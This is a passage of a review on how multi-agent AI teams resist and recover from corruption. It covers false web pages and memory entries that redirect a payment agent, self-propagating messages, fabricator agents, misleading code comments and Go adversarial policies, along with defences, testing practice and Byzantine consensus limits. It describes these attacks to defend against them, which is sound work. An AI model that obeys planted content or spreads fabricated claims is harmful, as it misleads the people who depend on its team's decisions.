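A hierarchy's resilience also depends on which agents are corrupted. When the researchers corrupted the agents that assign the work instead of those that carry it out, programming scores fell further, from 29.3 to 25.3 in Camel and from 26.8 to 22.0 in MetaGPT.

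Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, looked at random failures. At each round of discussion, every agent had a probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy at that failure rate, their measure is

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

They call this resilience, but it measures robustness, because the failures continue throughout. A team with accuracies of 80, 78, 72, 60, 40 and 20 per cent as $p$ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 scores 0.75, so on average it keeps three quarters of its clean performance. The score does not reflect how good that clean performance was, so a team that always gets a quarter of the answers right, whatever the failure rate, scores a perfect 1.

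In 30 randomly generated networks working on one type of chess problem, robustness generally rose with the number of agents and links. This seems to conflict with the results on self-propagating ideas, where fewer links meant less spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a team in which the infected agent could message everyone with one in which it could message only a single agent, which could then message the rest. In the second team, few agents adopted the idea because it usually failed to spread beyond the first recipient. However, the researchers had developed the messages for the fully connected team, so an attacker who designed them to spread in two steps might do better.

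Whether links help depends largely on what agents do with the messages they receive. Suppose each neighbour independently has a 10 per cent chance of sending a particular false claim. The table compares an agent that believes any claim it receives with one that believes only what most of its neighbours report.

| Neighbours | Believes any claim | Believes only a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
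| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

More links between agents make an agent easier to mislead if it accepts a single report, but harder to mislead if it compares reports. Comparison works well on a chess problem because every agent can work out an answer and random errors seldom agree. It works less well on a claim about a new payment arrangement, which the other agents may know nothing about. Their silence is then not evidence against the claim, and the agent handling payments may accept it on a single report.

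Even comparison stops helping if the neighbours' reports aren't independent, for example because they all read the same page.

### When is the group to blame?

When a group of agents fails, their interaction may not be the cause. If five agents read the same false page and all accept it, each might have accepted it alone. To find out, researchers have to run the same agents on the same inputs without letting them interact.

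In their review, Yang and colleagues distinguish several possible results of removing the interaction between agents. If the failure remains just as common, the group merely inherited a weakness of its members. If it becomes rarer, the interaction amplified it. If it disappears, it arose only because the agents' outputs combined, as when several harmless pieces of text form a harmful instruction. This comparison makes no sense for collusion, since agents that can't interact can't collude, so researchers have to keep the relationship between the agents and vary something else.

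Removing messages also takes away useful information, so the comparison needs results without an attack as well. For example:

| | No attack | Attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Agents work separately | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

In this invented case, communication makes the attack more damaging, but the communicating team still performs better under attack than the separate agents. Comparing only how much performance each system loses would therefore lead someone to choose the wrong one.

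The studies differ in how clearly they show that interaction between agents spreads a false input. In the experiment with six coding agents, the infected agent could act only through private messages, so the idea could not have reached the others without those messages. In the virtual towns, every agent saw the forged memo at the same time, so the first mistaken reactions could have occurred without any interaction.

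Yu and colleagues tested part of their loop by stopping honest agents from publishing articles. Acceptance remained high, so the effect did not require those articles. All agents could still find the fabricators' articles through search, and messages and memory remained available.

Agents' behaviour in public can be even harder to interpret. In Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, the cybersecurity expert Michael Riegler describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents seemed to have founded a religion and to be plotting an escape. People claimed to have written some of the most alarming posts themselves, and others had probably told their agents what to post, so an outside observer could easily have mistaken people's ideas for ones that spread from agent to agent.

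### Controlling membership and links

The simplest way to prevent a false input from spreading is to keep hostile agents out. Riegler found that many agents on Moltbook had orders to scam or hack other agents. A company can remove most of this danger by admitting only agents that it runs itself, each with a verified identity. But identity checks wouldn't have stopped the false payment, because every agent in that team was honest and authorised.

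A designer can also limit which agents communicate. In most teams only a few agents read material from outside, and they seldom need a direct link to the agent that handles money. Without that link, a false claim has to pass through other agents first. If it has a 30 per cent chance of surviving each step, it has a 9 per cent chance of surviving two and a 2.7 per cent chance of surviving three. But corrections also have to pass through more agents, and the team loses some of the redundancy that protects it against random failures.

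Shared files can connect agents that are otherwise separate. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes personal assistants that never communicate and have no common memory. One person's assistant summarises a report, the person uses the summary in a document for a colleague, and the colleague's assistant reads it. False content can pass between the assistants through the document, even though a map of their message links would show them as isolated. To separate two agents properly, a designer has to account for the files that people pass between them.

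In Yu and colleagues' simulated network, the pattern of message links affected how quickly claims spread, but it could not completely isolate any agent because every agent searched the same web.

### Challenging and inspecting messages

Huang and colleagues tested two defences that act on the content of messages. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's instructions that allows the agent to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before the message reaches its recipient. The table shows programming scores for Self-collaboration, a chain with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

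| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both defences, the team regained 31.7 of the 32.9 points that it lost to the coder with faulty instructions, or 96.4 per cent. Against inserted errors, it regained 93 per cent of the loss. The defences hardly changed performance when no agent was faulty. The Challenger probably worked so well because all the agents ran on the same model, so the tester could recognise many coding errors once it had permission to object. But agents built on one model also tend to share mistakes, which limits the defence.

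These tests used older models and only one faulty agent at a time. An attacker who controlled the Inspector could alter every message in the team, which would probably be worse than controlling one coder.

A more basic weakness of inspection by language models is that false comments can mislead them. When the researchers added a comment to incorrect code saying the bug had been fixed, all six systems could accept the code as correct. Running the code is a stronger test because a comment can't change the result. Self-collaboration already used a compiler, a program that catches violations of a programming language's rules, and inserted errors of that kind did it little harm. Errors that let the code run but made it do the wrong thing were more damaging. Obvious errors sometimes helped, because another agent demanded a correction and the faulty agent then fixed older mistakes too.

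Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's instructions made it nearly immune. However, an attacker could develop new messages against agents that already have the warning. Warnings can also do harm when every agent is honest, as they did in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment on agreement.

General caution was less effective against ordinary false facts. In Yu and colleagues' network, advance precautions worked less well than refutations of the specific claim. A plausible false detail about a supplier is harder to spot than an unexpected appeal to join a movement during a software project, because it resembles the other messages in the agent's inbox.

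When several agents answer the same question, the team can also compare their answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes a rule that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then chooses the answer most similar to a sufficiently large group of the others. This resembles Krum, the rule for combining learners' updates. Attacks against existing rules succeeded in up to 100 per cent of cases, but the new rule withstood every attack tested, including those designed against it. It requires most of the agents to be honest. It may also be less reliable when a single word matters, because "pay Northstar" and "pay Harbor" are very similar sentences.

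### Tracking where information came from

In the travel example, the planner might have been more careful if the summary had included the web page's address. Provenance tracking keeps this information attached to a statement as it moves through the system. A useful record contains the original source, the agents that passed the statement on, and what the source has authority to decide.

Authority matters because a source may be entitled to supply information without being entitled to set rules. An agent can take a room price from a hotel's website, for example, but the website has no authority over where the company sends its payments. If the agents made this distinction, the planner could store the claim about Harbor Clearing as an unconfirmed statement from an unknown website, and the payment agent could refuse to treat it as an instruction.

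Provenance also helps agents count evidence correctly. Suppose a fabricator publishes one article, four honest agents believe it, and each publishes a supporting article. A sixth agent that searches the web finds five articles that agree. If each article carries a complete record of its sources, the agent can see that the last four depend on the first and add no independent evidence.

Agents can easily lose the record of where information came from. Yang and colleagues point out that a series of exchanges can be unsafe even if each one is valid, because a translation, a summary or a memory update may drop the information about origin or purpose that a later check needs. A language model that combines ten documents into a paragraph doesn't reliably track which document supports which sentence.

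A system can label every output as untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted. This keeps a doubtful claim from being treated as trusted after an agent summarizes it. But if the reading agent looks at even one unknown page, its whole report becomes untrusted, and so does everything the planner writes after reading it. Before long, most of the shared memory may carry the label, and the payment agent will either reject useful information or learn to ignore the label. Labeling each statement separately reduces this problem, but requires the system to track which inputs influenced each statement.

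### Controlling what memory keeps

A team can check information before storing it, before retrieving it or before acting on it. Checking before storage prevents the most later harm, because one false entry can affect many tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false memories assistants stored, but none was reliable across models and against adaptive attackers.

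In some systems, a separate program selects what to store in memory after a conversation ends, so a check run during the conversation cannot cover the final memory. These systems need a check inside the memory program.

Making memory harder to change protects it, but an agent that can't update its memory can't learn. A company could require human approval for new rules while letting agents record ordinary facts freely. This would probably have stopped the planner from storing a payment instruction. An attacker might then phrase the rule as a fact, such as the claim that Northstar's invoices normally go through Harbor Clearing.

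Emergence AI's researchers suggest separating agents' memories and tools more strictly, according to Techno-Science. Private memories limit how many agents read a false entry directly. But false beliefs can still spread through messages and articles, as they did in Yu and colleagues' network, where every honest agent had a private memory.

For important actions, the last check may be the most reliable. In the travel example, the company could keep a register of suppliers' bank accounts that no agent can edit. Ordinary software would compare each payment with the register and block any mismatch, whether the false account came from a web page, a message or memory. This check works only when a trusted record exists, so it cannot confirm whether a hotel is pleasant or a market is about to grow.

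### Why recovery is harder than blocking

A defender can block a false statement by stopping it once, before it causes harm, but recovering from it requires finding every copy, every conclusion that agents drew from it and every action they took as a result.

Suppose the planner stores the false payment rule on Tuesday and someone discovers it on Thursday. Meanwhile the agents have added 40 more entries to the shared memory, 6 of which rely on the rule. One of these might be a budget that lists Harbor Clearing as a regular supplier. The company has three options:

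- Delete only the original rule. The 6 entries that rely on it remain, and an agent may reconstruct the rule from them.
- Restore Monday's copy of the memory, a step known as a rollback. This removes all 7 bad entries but also 34 good ones.
- Delete the 7 bad entries and keep the rest. This requires a record of which earlier entries each new one relied on.

Searching for the words "Harbor Clearing" would find some of the bad entries but miss any that record only that Northstar has changed its payment details. Even after a perfect rollback of the shared memory, the claim may return if the reading agent has it in its private notes or a colleague has saved it in a document. The company would therefore have to clean or isolate every store before restarting the agents. The team also needs a way to reverse or compensate for actions outside its memory, such as payments already sent, because a rollback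 can't undo them.

Removing the source of a false claim isn't enough to make a group of agents recover. In one part of their experiment, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricators but left existing articles and memories in place. Acceptance of the false claims barely declined. The honest agents still had their own notes, and they could find the old articles and publish new ones supporting the claims.

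Active correction worked better. The researchers compared refutations of particular claims with corrections by the platform and with more general precautions. In the best result, acceptance fell from 84.4 to 27.8 per cent, which still left more than a quarter of judgements wrong. The denial in Emergence AI's DeepSeek town also failed to stop the false version, which agents kept circulating after others had disproved it.

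Huang and colleagues report 96.4 per cent recovered performance with their Challenger and Inspector, which worked while the faulty agent was still active. The figure therefore measures robustness, not how well a team can repair its memory after removing a faulty member.

Yang and colleagues identify recovery as one of the main open challenges in securing groups of language-model agents. They argue that a description of a defence should specify which route of attack it covers, what it can observe, how it intervenes, which components it has to trust, and how the system recovers. Recovery probably gets less attention partly because testing it takes more time and computation. Researchers have to preserve the agents' memories and follow them through later tasks, whereas a test of blocking can end as soon as an agent accepts or rejects the false content. Emergence AI's experiment took more than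 850,000 model calls. A test that ended a day after the first attack would have missed the agent that returned to the malicious link after 46 hours.

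## Does passing one test of resilience predict passing another?

Passing one test of resilience is weak evidence that a team of agents will pass a different one. Good performance on clean inputs predicts robustness only when disturbances are mild, and robustness to one kind of corrupted input rarely carries over to another. Even a system that withstands every known attack can fail against an attacker who keeps looking for new ones.

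### One team, 27 tests

The broadest evidence comes from a simulation study by Li and colleagues, who also gave the separate formulas for robustness and recovery. They trained teams on 18 tasks:

- Six tasks use two robot hands, which push blocks, stack them or throw an object from one palm to the other.
- Six use quadrotors, small drones with four rotors that have to reach their targets without colliding.
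- Three concern traffic, with agents that control either the lights at junctions or cars driving in a line.
- Three concern voltage control, in which 6, 22 or 38 solar-power units keep a local grid's voltage within safe limits.

The study used 13 disturbances. Six falsify agents' observations with random noise, changes that alter an agent's next action as much as possible, or changes that an attacker has learned to make to cause long-term damage. The study applied each of these three methods either slightly to all agents or more strongly to one. Six others manipulate actions in the same ways. The last varies the environment, for example by adding obstacles or raising electricity demand, and the study counts its worst result in 50 trials.

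Li and colleagues tested each trained team once on clean inputs, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times from the damaged state that a disturbance had left behind. With five random seeds and 34 variants of the training settings, this gives

$$5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620$$

evaluations. Each trained team appears 27 times in that total, so the number of separate training runs is much smaller.

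The teams that performed best without disturbances also tended to be the most robust to mild ones and to recover best from them. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Under severe disturbances, robustness also predicted recovery poorly. An engineer can therefore prepare a team for small faults by training it to work better in general, but large faults need separate preparation and tests.

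Robustness to false observations poorly predicted robustness to manipulated actions or a changed environment. Teams that coped with small errors in all agents didn't necessarily cope with a large error in one. The two cases probably require different skills. An agent with a slightly wrong observation has to keep acting steadily, whereas the teammates of a badly misled agent have to work around it.

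The type of attack a system resisted best also depended on its training algorithm. MADDPG did better against manipulated actions, probably because it adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO did better against false observations. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two algorithms' centralised critic, but that explanation is doubtful because MADDPG has one too.

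The study's claim that different kinds of disturbance are "uncorrelated" is too strong, because the statistical tests show only that correlations are lower between kinds than within a kind. Li and colleagues also seem to have counted each pair of disturbances twice, which would make the results look more certain than they are. This matters most for the difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them, where the evidence was already weakest.

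Earlier defences show a similar pattern. M3DDPG prepares agents for small disturbances that affect all of them, but they fail when one agent faces a large disturbance. Li and colleagues also report that the Bayesian method for learning which teammates to trust, designed to counter manipulated actions, remains vulnerable to false observations. The method's original paper reported that it withstood such attacks, so the outcome may depend on the attack and the task.

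Two examples with pairs of quadrotors show that a system can recover well without being robust, or be robust without recovering well. In one, the drones returned to their targets after a disturbance ended, but constant observation noise kept pushing them slightly off position. In the other, the drones coped with extra obstacles but failed a recovery test that started them close to their target. One accelerated too hard and overshot, and neither could settle in the right place afterwards. The policy had learned to approach from further away, so the shorter flight was not easier.

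### Better training settings

Li and colleagues also found that choosing better training settings, without adding any defence, raised robustness by 34.78 per cent on average. Clean performance rose by 52.60 per cent and recovery by 60.34 per cent. The settings also raised the robustness of ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, by 65.83 per cent.

One useful change was to save the version of a team with the best combined score for clean performance, robustness and recovery, instead of the last version. This change alone raised robustness by 13.62 per cent but clean performance by only 2.85 per cent. Robustness can keep changing after clean performance has levelled off, so an engineer who monitors only clean performance may miss the best version. Letting the critic learn faster than the policies also helped.

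The average gains probably overstate what a new project would see. Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using the same combined performance they then reported. The best of 34 equally good variants would score about two standard deviations above their average by chance alone. Averaging over five seeds reduces these chance differences but doesn't remove them.

Settings that help separately may also work badly together. Li and colleagues recommend Leaky ReLU, a function inside the neural network that passes on a weak signal where the standard version passes on none. They also recommend switching off GAE, a common way to estimate how much better an action was than expected. But both changes had negative weights in their analysis of combined settings.

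Whether agents should share parameters can also depend on the task. Switching off sharing cut the return in one StarCraft task from 18.6 to 11.6, but raised it from about 19,300 to 28,300 for a simulated running robot whose joints are separate agents. Li and colleagues therefore recommend sharing parameters only among agents with similar roles.

All three algorithms in the study use gradients to adjust policies directly. The results may not hold for methods such as QMIX, which instead learns the value of each action and did badly under several of the observation attacks on StarCraft teams.

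### Old attacks and new attackers

Testing a system against a fixed set of disturbances can't show how it will cope with an adaptive attacker. The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go, where an attacker can't falsify the program's view of the board and can only make legal moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's parameters.

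Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and repeated the attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. This cyclic attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

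The adversary lost to amateurs but beat KataGo, which could beat professionals. KataGo's ordinary strength therefore did not predict its resistance to this opponent. Human experts also learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added cyclic positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues also trained a version through nine rounds, in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to defend against it. Both versions did very well against the attacks they had trained on, but new adversaries still beat them:

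| Defence | Games lost to attacks used in training | Games lost to a new adversary | New adversary's training compute, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions | None against the original adversary | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% | Less than 5% |

The new adversaries achieved their results against KataGo when it searched 512 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. When it searched 65,536 positions per move, other adversaries still won 56 per cent of games against a later version trained on cyclic positions and 42 per cent against the version with nine rounds of training. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat that too.

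Replaying all the old attacks would therefore have been badly misleading. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the cyclic one. People found the variations no harder to defend against than the original, but KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

KataGo has continued to develop since these results. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin spent months studying the program, but the newspaper describes calm, territorial play in the deciding game rather than a cyclic trap. The match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength and doesn't settle whether a newly trained adversary could still beat it.

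Other defences have gone through a similar cycle. *Position* (2025) describes how adversarial training countered single-step attacks, and attackers then developed multi-step ones. Research in 2025 also found that published defences for language models did much worse against adaptive attackers than in their original tests. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, searches for new attacks on each defence it tests. The most robust defences in its tests restricted where an agent could get the information it passes to a tool, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Rewording a message doesn't change its source, so these defences leave attackers fewer ways to adapt.

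### What a sound test should report

Testers should report clean performance alongside the average and worst results under corruption, as Ahmed did for path-finding robots. The worst result alone may not show that a defence makes the team too slow to be useful. Testers should also disturb observations, actions and the environment separately, at several strengths, and try each disturbance on one agent and on all of them.

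The worst result in a test depends on how hard the testers searched for it. Someone who tries 50 attacks on a team will usually find a worse result than someone who tries five on the same team. Even if every attack fails, the team may still have a weakness that the testers missed. Testers should therefore describe how hard they searched and train at least one new attack against the final version of the defence.

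Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by how much computation an adversary needs to beat a system. With unlimited computation, an attacker could win by training a better Go player, without exposing any specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation their attack used and checked that their adversary was weak against other opponents.

If a defence raises alarms, testers need to report the false alarms as well as the attacks it catches. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of corrupted messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. If one message in 10,000 is corrupted, fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. A team that stops for every alarm will spend far more time on false alarms than on real ones.

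Testers should measure recovery time separately from total performance after an attack, because the same total loss can come from a short or a long recovery. A warehouse team loses 10 minutes' work whether it runs at half speed for 20 minutes or at 90 per cent speed for 100 minutes, but the second recovery takes five times as long. Testers should also state what they count as a return to normal, for example at least 95 per cent of clean performance for ten minutes in a row.

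A single-agent baseline helps to show whether interaction between the agents caused a failure, but tests of language-model agents often lack one.

### What 44 evaluations leave out

In their 2026 review, Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of systems with several language-model agents. The table shows how many included information readers need to interpret the results.

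| What the evaluation includes | Works |
|---|---|
| A single-agent comparison, where one is possible | 6 of 21 |
| A comparison that changes the relationship between agents, where a single-agent version makes no sense | 12 of 36 |
| Agents that can join during a run | 2 of 44 |
| The exact number of agents | 18 of 44 |
| Information about the models | 32 of 44 |

The first two rows overlap because some works study several effects. Of the 21 works in the first row, 15 show that an attack succeeded against a team but can't show whether it would have succeeded as often against one agent. Where the number of agents is missing, a reader also can't check how many corrupted members the group withstood.

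Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they didn't all count the same thing. Suppose testers run a team of five agents ten times, and in six runs the attacker gets one agent to accept a false claim. The success rate is 60 per cent if the testers count runs and 12 per cent if they count each agent in each run. If the team still makes the right joint decision every time, the attacker's success rate at changing decisions is 0 per cent. Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit and defining success before comparing rates.

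Detailed records don't always explain a failure. Yang and colleagues found that, of twenty works that examined full records of what the agents did, only one reported how the events depended on each other. Without that information, a tester may know that one agent received a false message and another made a payment, but not whether the message caused the payment. Replaying the run without the message would test this directly.

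The audit's main findings don't cover adaptive attackers, false alarms or recovery time, so they can't show how often researchers omit them. The tests are also simpler than many real workplaces. Nearly all use a fixed group of agents, and ten use deception games or negotiations. Yang and colleagues warn that a benchmark failure doesn't show that the same failure is common in deployed systems.

### From simulation to physical systems

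Li and colleagues ran their evaluations in simulators, but they call the test environments "real-world" because these simulate actual robots or use data from real systems. They expect the policies for robotic hands and quadrotors to transfer directly to physical robots with the same dynamics. That condition is hard to meet because a real drone faces gusts, worn propellers and delays that a simulator may leave out or get wrong.

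The traffic tests are further from real streets than the description suggests. The traffic-light task uses an artificial 5×5 grid. The original set of tasks also includes a network of 28 junctions in Monaco, but Li and colleagues left it out because the agents controlling its junctions differ in what they can observe and do.

More encouragingly, clean performance correlated with robustness to changes in the environment (above 0.88) and with recovery from them (above 0.95). Good results in simulation may therefore carry over to a physical system if it differs from the simulator in ways similar in kind and size to the changes tested. However, some of those changes affected the scoring, such as the penalty for a collision, rather than the physics. Varying a simulator's settings also can't test for effects that the simulator leaves out.

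Research on connected cars compares simulated and real data more directly. Both the vehicle-shifting attack by Zhang, Zhang and Mao and their defence against it worked less well on recordings from real roads than in simulated traffic. Because the simulation overstated both the danger and the protection, a tester can't correct for it just by assuming that real results will be worse.

The tests with a spoofed drone and with real lidar showed that some attacks work outside a simulator. But they measured the effect on a single drone or a sensor, not how well a team of autonomous machines keeps working or recovers.

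A useful next step would be to take several quadrotor policies that differ widely in simulated robustness and fly them on real drones under the same sensor errors. Even if every policy did worse on the real drones, the simulator would still help in choosing between them if their ranking stayed the same.

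## Why does resisting corruption take time?

Resisting corruption takes time because a group has to exchange messages, gather evidence or run extra computations before it can trust its next action. These steps lengthen the decision delay, the time between an event and the system's action on it. Better engineering can remove some of the delay, but theorists have proved that part of it is unavoidable. Groups that choose between options by spreading opinions from neighbour to neighbour also tend to become less accurate when they decide faster.

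### Agreement takes rounds

Four robots needed two rounds of messages to tolerate one Byzantine robot, one for the order and one to compare what they had received. In general, a group tolerating $f$ faulty members needs at least $f+1$ rounds in the worst case. *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* (Fischer and Lynch, 1982) proved this for unsigned messages. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) extended the proof to signed messages, and to faulty members whose only fault is failing to pass messages on. The result covers deterministic protocols, which make no random choices, in groups of at least $f+2$ members.

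Suppose several robots agree to use the lowest aisle number that any of them proposes. Robot A proposes aisle 7 and the others propose aisle 8, but A breaks down while sending, so only B receives the 7. If the robots decided now, B would go to aisle 7 and the others to aisle 8. In a second round B can pass the 7 on, but B may also break down after telling only C. Each new breakdown can leave one robot with a number that the others lack. If $f$ robots break down over $f+1$ rounds, at least one round has no breakdown, and after that round all the working robots have the same numbers.

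No protocol can guarantee a safe decision within $f$ rounds if $f$ robots may crash. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, gives a proof in which an adversary crashes one robot per round. The adversary looks for two situations that differ only in whether a certain robot received a message, but that lead the group to different decisions. It then crashes that robot before the robot can tell anyone. The remaining robots can't distinguish the two situations, so they have to decide the same way in both, which contradicts the assumption that the decisions differ. The adversary can thus keep the outcome open until the end of round $f-1$, and one more crash prevents a safe decision in round $f$.

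If $f = 3$ and a round takes 50 milliseconds, agreement takes up to 200 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time, and each additional fault the group must tolerate adds 1.5 metres.

A Byzantine member can also deliberately withhold an order until the last round. Suppose A signs orders for aisles 7 and 8, sends "7" to every honest robot, and gives "8" to an accomplice, which shows it to a single honest robot in the last round. That robot has proof that A is Byzantine and goes to the default aisle, while the others go to aisle 7. Dolev and Strong's protocol prevents this by having a robot accept an order in round $k$ only if it carries $k$ different signatures. An order accepted in round $f+1$ therefore has at least one honest robot's signature, and that robot has already sent the order to everyone. Each robot passes on only the first two different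 orders it accepts, because two are enough to prove that A is Byzantine. This limit makes the number of messages grow with the square of the group's size, rather than exponentially as in earlier protocols.

#### When fewer rounds are enough

The worst case requires a new failure in almost every round. A protocol designed to stop early needs only $\min(f'+2,\, f+1)$ rounds, where $f'$ is the number of members that actually fail. When no member fails, a group built to tolerate three faults can decide in two rounds instead of four, and the vehicle travels 3 metres instead of 6 while it does so.

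Random choices can also speed up agreement. According to Decentralized Thoughts, randomised protocols can reach agreement in an expected number of rounds that doesn't grow with the size of the group. A run can still take $f+1$ rounds, but the probability of this becomes exponentially small.

A group can also settle for less than full agreement. Dolev and Strong mention a weaker version, Crusader Agreement, that takes two rounds however many faults the group must tolerate. Some honest members may conclude that the sender is faulty while others accept its order, but no two honest members accept different orders. Chaudhuri, Herlihy and colleagues (1998) studied groups that may end with up to $k$ different decisions. If members fail only by crashing, such a group needs $\lfloor f/k \rfloor + 1$ rounds to tolerate $f$ crashes. Robots that can use either of two charging stations could therefore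 tolerate three crashes in two rounds instead of four. Two vehicles deciding which one crosses a junction first can't use this approach, because they need a single decision.

### What if messages have no deadline?

Counting rounds makes sense only if members know when a round is over. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that without a limit on message delays, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one member may stop working. This holds even when no member lies and every message eventually arrives exactly once. The members have no synchronised clocks, so they can't tell a slow member from one that has stopped.

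The proof begins with the robots' starting votes. Some sets of votes lead the group to choose aisle 7, and others lead it to choose aisle 8. Changing one robot's vote at a time can turn a set of the first kind into one of the second, so at some point a single robot's vote seems to change the outcome. If that robot stops at the start, the others have to decide without learning its vote, so the starting votes alone can't have determined the outcome. Fischer and colleagues then show that the network can always deliver the oldest waiting message at a moment that leaves the outcome open. If this repeats forever, every message is delivered and every robot keeps working, but the group never decides.

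The difficulty comes from members that may stop partway through the protocol. If all failures happen before the start and a majority of members are working, a protocol by Fischer and colleagues always reaches a decision. They also note that their theorem doesn't rule out agreement in practice, since a group can accept a protocol that decides with probability 1 or rely on realistic limits on timing. According to *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, a deterministic guarantee requires limits on both message delays and differences in the members' speed.

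A deadline restores the guarantee, but it has to allow for slow messages. A simple protocol may wait out the whole deadline in each of its $f+1$ rounds even if most messages arrive much earlier. Lynch, Stockmeyer and colleagues (1991) found a way to wait for the full time-out at most once when members fail by stopping. The total is then about

$$2f\delta + T$$

where $T$ is the longest time-out and $\delta$ is the longest delay that actually occurs. With $f = 3$, a time-out of 50 milliseconds and messages that take at most 5, the total falls from 200 to 80 milliseconds, or 2.4 metres for the vehicle.

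With a short deadline, a group may mistake a slow member for a failed one. Some protocols preserve agreement despite such mistakes, but Dutta and Guerraoui proved in *The Inherent Price of Indulgence* that these protocols need at least $f+2$ rounds even when every message is on time. In the vehicle example, this protection adds another 50 milliseconds.

### Practical Byzantine fault tolerance

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a widely known protocol for networks with unpredictable delays. Several computers run copies of the same service, and the protocol makes them carry out requests in the same order. One computer, the primary, proposes the order, and the others act as backups. With $3f+1$ computers, the protocol works as follows:

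1. A client sends a request to the primary, which gives it a number and sends this proposal to every backup. This is the pre-prepare phase.
2. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepts the proposal notifies all the other computers. A computer is ready when it has the proposal and $2f$ matching messages from different backups.
3. In the commit phase, each ready computer notifies all the others. A computer carries out the request once it has $2f+1$ matching commit messages, including its own.
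4. The client accepts a result when $f+1$ computers have sent it the same one, because at least one of them must be honest.

The prepare phase stops a Byzantine primary from giving the same number to two requests. With four computers, any two groups of three share at least two members. At most one of those two is Byzantine, so at least one is honest and won't support both requests. The commit phase preserves the order of requests if the group later replaces the primary.

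Almost everyone writes to everyone else in two of the phases. When all $n$ computers work properly, the three phases take $2n(n-1)$ messages per request:

| Faults tolerated | Computers | Messages between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 180 |
| 10 | 31 | 1,860 |
| 33 | 100 | 19,800 |

The delay grows much more slowly than the traffic. From request to reply, a message normally has to travel from one computer to another five times in a row, whatever the value of $f$. The $f+1$ bound concerns the worst case, in which several Byzantine primaries in succession can each force the group to wait for a time-out and choose a replacement.

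Castro and Liskov ran a file service on their protocol that was only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one on a standard test. Much of the time saved came from replacing slow public-key signatures with faster authentication codes in normal operation. The test is old, and the primary was not faulty during it. It is also a poor measure of how long agreement alone takes, because a file service spends time on many other things.

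The protocol doesn't depend on timing to keep honest computers in agreement, so an attacker who slows the network can delay a decision but can't make those computers carry out different requests. Castro and Liskov point out that earlier systems lacked this protection. There, an attacker could slow down honest members until the group classified them as faulty and excluded them, which is usually easier than taking control of one. Waiting for messages to flow again is acceptable for a payment system but not for a vehicle approaching an obstacle.

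### Discarding values slows convergence

Agents that repeatedly average their values with their neighbours' need time to converge, even though they don't vote on a final decision. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) explains that under plain averaging, disagreement shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well its parts are linked. W-MSR, which drops extreme values before averaging, in effect cuts some of those links at every step.

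If five honest robots, all linked to one another, start with values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, plain averaging with equal weights brings them all to 10 in one round. Under W-MSR with $F = 1$, the robot at 8 drops the 12 and moves to 9.5, the robot at 12 drops the 8 and moves to 10.5, and the other three move to 10. The gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, so it takes five rounds to fall from 4 to below 0.01. At 50 milliseconds per round, W-MSR takes 200 milliseconds longer than plain averaging, even though there is no attacker.

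More links would reduce this delay, but they may be impossible on a large floor. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) lets agents also use values that neighbours relay from further away, so the network needs fewer direct links. However, relayed values may arrive at different times, so an agent may combine new values with old ones.

### Evidence takes time

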